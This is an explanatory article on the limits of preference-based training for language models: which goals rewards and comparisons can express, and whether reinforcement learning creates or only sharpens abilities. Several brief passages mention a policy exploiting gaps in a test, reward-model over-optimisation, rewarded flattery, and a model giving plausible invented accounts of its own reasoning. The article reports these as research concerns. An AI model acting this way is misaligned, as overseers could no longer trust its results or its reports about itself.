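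The argument is correct but weaker than it sounds, because the formula builds the reward from the policy the developer already wanted. Suppose a developer wants a model to simulate a fair coin, and the reference model says "heads" 90% of the time. At β = 0.1, the formula gives tails 0.22 points more than heads, so raters would have to choose tails 55% of the time. If the reference model said "heads" 60% of the time, they would have to choose tails 51% of the time. Real raters would have no reason to prefer either and would pick each equally often, so the rewards would be equal and the model would stay at 90% heads. Someone would have to calculate the right labels from the desired probabilities, and a developer who knows those probabilities could train the model on coin tosses instead.

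*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning in general. For every fixed, non-random policy, there is a reward that makes it optimal, a result Skalse and Abate call "rather trivial". They ask instead whether a reward ranks all policies correctly. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex task, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too.

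### Turning comparisons into rewards

A more useful argument doesn't require anyone to know the target policy. Wang and colleagues proved that if raters' choices follow a hidden reward, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy from comparisons. It needs no more attempts at the task than it would if it saw the reward directly. Their method places an interface between the algorithm and the raters:

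1. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that fit the comparisons so far, and one fixed attempt as a baseline.
2. When the algorithm requests the reward for a new attempt, the interface checks how far above or below the baseline each function places it.
3. If the functions nearly agree, the interface returns their value without consulting anyone.
4. If they disagree, raters compare the attempt with the baseline several times, and the share of wins gives the difference in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 73% means one point. The interface then discards the functions that no longer fit.

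The number of comparisons depends on how complicated the reward may be, and does not grow with the length of training. The theorem has four conditions:

- A true reward exists, and the initial set of functions includes it.
- The chance of choosing one attempt over another depends only on the difference in reward, through a known function.
- The slope of that function never falls below some positive number α.
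- The learning algorithm tolerates small errors in the reward.

The bound on the number of comparisons grows as 1/α². Under the Bradley–Terry model, allowing rewards to differ by up to five points instead of one multiplies the bound by about 870, other things being equal. When the gap is large, raters nearly always make the same choice, so the exact gap is hard to estimate from the share of wins.

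Two lemmas show why the conditions on the choice function matter. Comparisons may not identify the best policy if developers don't know the function, even when only two functions are possible. They may also fail to identify it if raters always pick the better attempt. Suppose an agent can get outcome B for certain or take an even gamble between A and C. If raters always rank A above B and B above C, their choices don't show whether B is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C, so the agent can't learn whether to gamble.

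The theorem also fails when preferences form cycles, because no hidden reward fits them. In that case, Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner, the equilibrium that Nash learning seeks. It always exists if the policy may choose at random, and they find it by treating the problem as a game between two learners. Developers can therefore keep using the same kind of comparison when preferences form cycles, but they must accept a different definition of the best policy.

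### When the size of an improvement matters

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that a ranking fits many different reward functions. This becomes a practical problem when training improves some answers at the expense of others. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), Whitfill and Slocum report a DPO run in which the average loss fell, but 27% of test prompts ended with a higher loss than at the start. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices don't show which prompts matter most. If one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another improves the wording of two harmless answers, the second wins two comparisons out of three. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no method using only such rankings can always select the best available model.

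In principle, raters' hesitation could reveal the size of an improvement, as it does in Wang and colleagues' theorem. But nearly everyone will prefer the corrected answer whether the correction removes an obvious spelling mistake or the medical error, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two corrections as equally valuable. Most datasets also have only one label per pair, which gives no measure of hesitation.

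Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, apply the problem to reasoning. They assume that a pretrained model has a fixed set of skills and that post-training only teaches it which skill to use. The model can't tell all prompts apart, so it must use the same skill on those that look alike. Suppose three mathematics problems look alike to it. Solving them directly scores 1, 1 and 0, while checking each step scores 0.9, 0.9 and 1. Direct solutions win two of the three comparisons, although checking has the higher average, 0.93 against 0.67.

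Zhao and colleagues proved that for any pretrained model and any training method, there is some goal on which the result is poor even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons. On that goal, the best achievable model beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of skills. The theorem concerns the worst goal, so typical losses may be much smaller. It offers a reason why RLHF might discourage a model from going back over its reasoning. Developers can tell raters not to penalise unnecessary checking, but only if they already know that checking helps.

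Asking labellers how much better one answer is than another, instead of only which is better, removes this limit in theory. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 amounts. On the study's scale, replacing a meaningless error message with a complete answer to a question about data structures was worth 6.34, while a slightly more formal explanation of the nuclear family was worth 0.13. Labelling took 6–10% longer than plain comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less error than a model trained on choices alone. The theoretical guarantee requires data on every prompt and answer, and assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a labeller. The labellers also didn't have to pay, so the amounts they gave may differ from what they would pay in practice.

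### What a score for one answer leaves out

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested it for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action, and found simple counterexamples. Suppose a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions will do. No Markov reward makes the four policies that do this better than all others.

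A score that adds up points for each word can't favour consistent spelling over a mixture of British and American. If wholly British and wholly American spelling both earn the maximum, a mixture must earn it too. An RLHF reward model avoids this problem within an answer because it reads the whole text, but the problem returns between conversations. If two job applicants have identical records but different names, a developer may accept either decision as long as both applicants get the same one. Separate scores for the two answers can't express that requirement, but raters can specify it by judging both answers together.

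Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient method that checks whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, constructs it. The method requires a complete list of situations and actions, which no one has for open-ended conversation.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. The preferences are between histories, or between gambles over histories, and must satisfy five axioms:

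- Completeness: the person prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

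If only the first four axioms hold, a reward that depends on the whole history can still express the preferences. RLHF reward models can read a whole conversation, so the preferences they represent need not satisfy the fifth axiom. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives keeping a promise and telling a coherent story as examples of goals that step-by-step rewards cannot easily express.

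Completeness, the assumption that people can rank any two options or judge them equally good, is harder to defend. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the reward hypothesis excludes goals whose values people cannot compare. A rater may be unable to choose between a comforting reply and a frank one, even after the comforting one is slightly improved. Equal scores can't represent this, because the improved reply would then score higher than the frank one. A "cannot compare" option would let raters report the problem, but developers would still need a rule for choosing which reply the model gives.

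### Variety, fairness and calibration

A policy that follows each of two plans half the time gets the average of their rewards, so a mixture can never get more reward than the better plan. This rules out many goals about a model's answers as a whole. For example, a developer who wants users to hear different jokes would prefer a mixture to a model that always tells joke A or always tells joke B. The KL penalty favours some mixtures, but only because they resemble the reference model. Raters can instead compare sets of five jokes, and training can reward each set as a whole. This removes the limit for variety within a set, though raters have five times as much to read.

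Fairness between groups has the same structure. Suppose one plan is worth 0.9 to group A and 0.3 to group B, and a second plan reverses those values. Alternating between them gives both groups an average of 0.6, which is better for the worst-served group than either plan alone. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can rank policies the same way as a goal with several objectives only if the goal is a weighted sum of those objectives. Apart from a few trivial cases, this excludes maximising the value to the worst-served group and giving one objective strict priority over another.

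Comparisons between answers don't solve the fairness problem, because they don't show whether group A is better off than group B. Developers need ratings on a common scale, a separate reward for each group, and a training method that uses the groups' average rewards, as MaxMin-RLHF does. Skalse and Abate point out that an algorithm can follow the gradient of any smooth combination of these averages.

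A score for a single answer can also specify calibration, as Damani and colleagues' formula does, even though calibration seems to be a property of many answers. The raters must know whether the answer is correct, and the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, raising the stated confidence from 70% to 100% gains 0.09 if the answer is right and loses 0.51 if it is wrong. Raters who only prefer confident correct answers and hesitant wrong ones don't supply the ratio of that gain to that loss. A formula supplies it more reliably than a richer comparison would.

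### Risk and firm limits

Many people would rather have a guaranteed reward of 5 than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Skalse and Abate proved that, under standard conditions, if an agent maximises the total of one reward, no other Markov reward can make it risk-averse about that total. Bowling and colleagues show that one example of the problem disappears if the reward can also depend on what happened earlier. A reward for a whole conversation can therefore express caution, for instance by using the square root of the final value. Raters would have to compare gambles to show how cautious the agent should be, because comparing guaranteed outcomes doesn't reveal it.

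Limits on how often something may happen are harder to specify with preferences. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful model that gives harmful answers no more than 1% of the time.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmful answers | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2% | No |
| B | 0.7 | 0% | Yes |
| C | 0.5 | 0% | Yes |
| A and C, half the time each | 0.7 | 1% | Yes |
| B and C, half the time each | 0.6 | 0% | Yes |

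The developer prefers B to A, but prefers the mixture of A and C to the mixture of B and C. This breaks the independence axiom, so no single reward can express the rule, even one that depends on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. Developers can keep separate scores for helpfulness and harm. Skalse and Abate cite an algorithm that maximises one while holding the other to a threshold. Comparisons show which answer is more harmful but not whether either is harmful enough to count, so raters also have to give yes-or-no labels.

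### Hidden steps and later effects

Two answers can contain the same words even if the model read the source for one and guessed the other. A reward that depends only on the words must give both the same score. If raters compare complete records of the work instead, the reward can distinguish them, as long as the records are accurate.

Some goals concern what an agent could have done, which even a complete record of its behaviour may not show. Skalse and Abate's example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it does. For each known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies correctly for such a goal, but apart from trivial cases no single reward does so in every environment. A similar goal in software work is that the user can always undo the agent's changes. A log with no undo command doesn't show whether undoing would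 have worked. Where possible, developers can run the undo procedure on a copy of the system and show raters the result, so that raters can judge whether the goal was met.

Comparisons must also be extended in time to capture delayed effects. Rating advice after seeing its outcome, as Liang and colleagues proposed, works when the effect comes from one conversation and appears soon. It doesn't cover a user who slowly comes to depend on the model, or a restaurant that becomes overcrowded because the model recommends it to everyone. To specify that a model should avoid such effects, people would have to compare what happens over months to groups of users who have different models. Each trial would provide only one comparison between two policies.

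## Can training reach the behaviour from the starting model?

Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that the policy writes. If the starting model never produces a behaviour during training, neither raters nor a reward model can prefer it, even if people would recognise it at once.

### How rare the behaviour can be

In the strict mathematical sense, training can reach almost any behaviour. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so it has some chance of producing any finite answer. In practice, the limit is how many answers a developer can sample.

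A behaviour with probability p takes 1/p samples on average to appear once. Training must then make it common. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use the exact solution to the training objective to show how much reward this takes. If the behaviour scores Δ points more than the other answers, its odds rise by a factor of e^(Δ/β). To reach even odds it needs

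Δ = β ln((1 − p) / p)

| Starting probability | Samples needed to see it once, on average | Reward advantage for even odds | Chance of appearing in a group of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1.4β | 97% |
| 0.2% | 500 | 6.2β | 3% |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 13.8β | 0.002% |

If a behaviour's starting probability is one in a million instead of 0.2%, producing it takes 2,000 times as many samples, but the reward advantage needed to make it common only about doubles, to 13.8β. At β = 0.1, that is 1.4 points, which in the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to 80% of raters preferring the answer. Ordinary preferences are therefore strong enough to make even a one-in-a-million behaviour common, but the hard part is getting the policy to produce it during training.

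*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how training can fail to reach a behaviour. If every answer in a GRPO group fails a program's check, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards for that prompt don't change the policy. This is most likely to happen on the hardest problems, where the model has the most to learn.

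Seeing the behaviour once is not enough either. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified case that the expected change in a token's logit, the raw score behind its probability, is proportional to the token's current probability. The expected change is therefore about 2,000 times as large for a token with a probability of 0.2% as for an equally good token with a probability of one in a million. Each reward for a common good answer also takes probability away from rarer answers, including better ones.

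### Why imitation usually comes first

Demonstrations let developers skip most of this search, because SFT directly raises the probability of the demonstrated behaviour. In the backtracking experiment, for example, Llama's resets had reached 0.2% after SFT, and preference training then made them common.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested how much imitation is enough. Three small models had to apply two operations to five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, so that 9 becomes 2. Each problem combined two to four operations. Qu gave the models different supervised training, then the same GRPO run, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table shows first-attempt success before and after GRPO.

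| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% |
| One operation, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% to 17% | 0.1% to 23% | 0.5% to 40% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% to 0% | 0% to 48% | 0% to 0% |
| Both operations, then 100 combined examples | 6% to 45% | 55% to 98% | 5% to 31% |
| Both operations, then 300 combined examples | 75% to 99% | 96% to 99% | 19% to 87% |

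After training on the separate operations, the two Qwen models could perform each one perfectly. But they never combined them correctly in 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems, and GRPO did not improve them. Before GRPO, Gemma also solved none of the test problems. But Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts, so GRPO had some correct answers to reinforce. A developer should therefore look for the behaviour on the training prompts, since a benchmark may not show it.

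These results help explain a disagreement over whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. A 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues found that it can. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended two-part combinations in the SFT data to problems with three to five parts, but did not improve results when the data contained no combinations. In Qu's account, the outcome depends on whether any complete solution appears during training.

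Imitation gives a model a start but may not generalise well. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), SFT mainly taught models the pattern of its examples, while reinforcement learning on combined tasks generalised better to tasks outside the training range. Reinforcement learning on the separate skills did little to teach models to switch between them.

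### Creating ability or sharpening it

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the evidence comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, while a trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 45% of the problems on average and the base model solves 10%. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solves 99.9% of them at least once on average, and the trained model solves 50%.

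Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with RLVR did better than their base models on one attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. A model can reach the right number by luck, so the researchers also read the reasoning behind rare successes. Of 25 school mathematics problems that the base model seldom solved, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. They concluded that current RLVR does not create new reasoning patterns, whereas distillation from a stronger model can.

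Wu and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which NVIDIA had trained with RLVR for an unusually long time, with its base model question by question. They allowed 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. The trained model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model with a success rate of one in 8,192 may or may not succeed in 8,192 attempts. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses. The "invisible leash" in the paper's title is the trained model's tendency to stay within what the base model could already do.

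The lost questions matter less to an ordinary user, who won't ask thousands of times. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, an earlier version of the NVIDIA model succeeded on the first attempt 96% of the time, while the base model did so 12% of the time. The base model reached 100% only when given 2,048 attempts per question.

In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA argues for prolonged training. It trained a model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU hours. When progress stalled, it replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so that the KL penalty no longer held the policy near its starting point. First-attempt scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Sharpening could also produce these gains, since first-attempt scores don't measure what the base model could do with more attempts.

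Yao and colleagues suggest why long training might eventually reach behaviours that shorter training doesn't. Early on, training raises the probability of good answers that are already common. Once those are nearly certain, their probability can hardly rise further, and an occasional better answer can begin to displace them. Drawing more samples per prompt should also help. In *BroRL* (2025), a model that had stalled after 3,000 steps improved its mathematics score from 61.7 to 62.9 with 512 samples per prompt, but only to 62.0 with 16. The gain is small, but it fits the arithmetic, since a behaviour with a probability of 0.2% has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 512 samples and a 3% chance in 16.

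The strongest claim of new ability comes from *KARL* (2026), in which Databricks trained agents to search collections of documents. On one task, the better of two attempts by the trained agent outscored the best of 16 by its base model. On another, the trained agent at least partly solved 37.2% of the prompts that the base model had failed 16 times, although Databricks had left those prompts out of training.

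Sixteen failed attempts don't show that a model can't solve a problem, however. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16, so the base model may have been able to solve many of the "unsolved" prompts. Making the same good answers eight times as frequent could also explain why two attempts by the trained model beat 16 by the base model. *KARL* is good evidence that training made the agent much more useful, but weaker evidence that it created abilities the base model lacked.

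### When each side is right

Li and Liu distinguish elicitation, which makes reachable behaviour more reliable, from creation, which makes new behaviour reachable. They call a behaviour reachable if the model can produce it within a realistic budget, so whether training elicited or created a behaviour depends on the budget chosen. If a behaviour appears once in 1,000 tries, someone who samples 16 answers from the starting model will probably miss it and count it as new after training, while someone who samples 8,192 will almost certainly find it.

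They also argue that the algorithm alone doesn't determine whether training elicits behaviour the model can already produce or creates new behaviour. Reinforcement learning near a reference model mostly elicits existing behaviour, and so does SFT on answers the model could have written itself. SFT on solutions from a stronger model can create new behaviour. Reinforcement learning can too, if developers combine it with something that changes which attempts the model makes, such as search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps.

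Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 25% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in a million tries, so a reward given only for finishing would almost never occur. If a program can check each step, about one try in four at each step can be rewarded. If training then raises the success rate on every step to 90%, the model completes the whole task about 35% of the time.

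Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested whether RL creates new abilities in a task of this kind. A seven-billion-parameter model answered questions such as the nationality of a film's director, which required finding the director's name before searching for the nationality. With 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt, the base model solved 77 of 100 questions and the GRPO model solved 81. A model trained to imitate expert searches on the same training problems solved 73. On a single attempt, the GRPO model did slightly worse than the base model (33.5% against 36.3%), whereas sharpening should have made it do better.

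The GRPO model gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so the evidence of widening is only suggestive. The contrast with imitation is firmer, since GRPO solved nine questions that the imitating model could not and missed only one that the imitating model solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Imitation had narrowed the model's search strategies from about 40 different sequences per question to 15, while the GRPO model had about 45. Even so, Zhai and colleagues attribute GRPO's gain to reweighting strategies the base model already had. They saw no change in mathematics, but their training included none, so that result doesn't settle the dispute about mathematics.

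Cai and colleagues used a stronger model to extend the range of mathematics problems that a model could solve. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained it on the stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

Most RLVR on problems that a model answers in one go therefore sharpens abilities the model already has. The stronger evidence that training can create new abilities comes from cases where the model gets new information from a teacher, interacts with tools, or explores far more. Most of these studies used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't establish a limit for larger models or longer runs.

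### What carries over to human feedback

Behaviours that the starting model rarely produces are hard to reinforce with RLHF too, because PPO and GRPO learn from the policy's own answers, regardless of whether a program or a reward model scores them. According to Li and Liu, base models already produce many forms of instruction following, formatting and style. Training can therefore usually reach these behaviours.

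Human comparisons have an advantage over a pass-or-fail program when every attempt fails, because a person can still say which came closest. The simulated robot learned its backflip this way, since raters could prefer a half-turn to a fall before any attempt succeeded. This works only if raters can see partial progress. Two failed proofs may look equally good to a rater even though one is a single step from success.

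DPO also loosens the sampling limit, because its pairs can include answers that the policy would never write. For example, the backtracking pairs already contained resets. But likelihood displacement can still keep the preferred answer from becoming common.

Long exploration transfers badly to RLHF because reward models make mistakes. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives top marks to one bad answer in 1,000, and excellent answers appear once in a million. A million samples will then contain about 1,000 false successes and one real one, and training will reinforce the false ones. *Scaling Up RL* could train for thousands of steps partly because programs checked the answers. In RLHF, training for that long risks over-optimisation, and resetting the reference model removes one of the limits on over-optimisation. Pass@k is also hard to measure in RLHF, since people can't judge thousands of attempts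 per prompt and a reward model will count some failures as successes.

### How little one comparison tells the model

One comparison gives at most one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. If raters are right 84% of the time, as the earlier estimate suggested, that maximum falls to about 0.37 bits. Picking out one behaviour from a million equally plausible ones takes about 20 bits, so it needs at least 55 such comparisons. This minimum assumes that every pair divides the remaining possibilities in half, which real pairs rarely do.

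A program's pass-or-fail verdict also provides at most one bit of information per attempt on average, and much less when the result is predictable. An attempt yields one bit at a success rate of 50%, about 0.02 bits at 0.2%, and about 0.00002 bits at one in a million.

A demonstration gives the model far more information than a single final reward, because every token shows it what to write next. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites estimates of tens to thousands of bits per supervised example. On-policy distillation, which recent recipes use to merge specialist models, also gives feedback on every token. *SRPO* (2026) reports that such methods need 10 to 100 times fewer updates to match reinforcement learning from a single final reward.

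A training signal that carries more information doesn't always produce a better model. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* found that reinforcement learning could outperform distillation, even though its signal is sparse. Much of the information in a demonstration concerns the teacher's wording, which may not matter. When a program instead rewards every correct answer equally, the model can use whichever method works best for it.

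Developers can also get more from comparisons they have already collected. Kim and colleagues analysed training the policy to match the differences between a reward model's scores, instead of training it on noisy choices sampled from those scores. In their theory, a hundredfold increase in data then cuts the error by a factor of about 100 rather than 10, though the reward model's mistakes remain.

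| Signal | What one example supplies | What the developer needs first | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | At most one bit | Two answers that differ in the relevant way | Raters prefer the wrong answer |
| Program's check | At most one bit, and almost none if success is very rare | An exact test of success | The policy exploits a gap in the test |
| Demonstration | A whole answer | A person or model that can do the task | The model copies flaws or learns only a narrow method |
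| On-policy distillation | Feedback on every token | A teacher that can judge the model's own attempts | The model inherits the teacher's errors |

### Choosing a method for a target behaviour

A developer with a particular behaviour in mind can work through four questions before paying for a training run.

1. Can people compare it? Write about 20 pairs that differ only in the target behaviour. If the difference appears only across many answers or after a delay, compare sets of answers or later outcomes instead.
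2. Can they judge it? Test raters on examples with known answers, under the usual time limits. If they often choose wrongly, give them better evidence or use a program.
3. Does the starting model ever do it? Sample 500 answers to the training prompts. If none shows the behaviour, its rate is probably below 0.6% (with 95% confidence). Verma advises checking the code that extracts and scores answers when every reward is zero, since the fault may lie there. If the behaviour really is missing, add demonstrations, reward smaller steps or choose another base model.
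4. Can anyone check the result afterwards? Set aside a test that training never uses and that doesn't rely on the same raters or reward model. Without one, a rising reward is not evidence of success.

A polite tone is easy to train. Raters can recognise it in a single answer, though people from different cultures may draw the line differently. If the starting model is polite 20% of the time, raising that to 50% requires a reward advantage of 1.4β for polite answers, where β is the KL penalty coefficient. At β = 0.1, raters need to choose the polite answer only 53% of the time. SFT on a few good examples may be enough, and RLHF can refine the result. The final test should include prompts in which the user is wrong, because raters may have rewarded agreement along with courtesy.

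When the mathematics is hard, comparing proofs by reading them is the wrong training signal for correctness, because a persuasive but incorrect proof can win. A proof checker such as Lean gives a better signal. If the model proves a theorem once in 500 attempts, RLVR can reinforce those successes, preferably with large groups of samples. If it never succeeds, developers can add worked proofs or split the theorem into lemmas that the checker can verify separately. An expert must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Human comparisons are useful at the end, for choosing the clearer of two correct proofs.

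When no one can check whether a model is being honest, the obstacle to training honesty is rating it, because the starting model already gives honest answers some of the time. Suppose a user asks a model how it arrived at an answer. The model can easily write a true account or admit that it doesn't know, so a small sample of its replies will include both. But a rater can't tell a true account from a plausible invention, either during training or in a later test.

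*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys rewards that need no human judge, such as a model's certainty or the agreement between its answers. Neither ensures that a model's account of itself is true, because a model that confidently gave the same false account every time would receive the full reward. A developer can instead create cases where the truth is known, for example by planting a hint in a prompt, comparing the model's answers with and without it to see whether it had an effect, and rewarding the model for admitting that effect. The developer can then test the model on kinds of hint that were not used in training. Good results would be some reason to trust the model's other accounts of itself, but the developer would still have no direct measure of how often those accounts are true.
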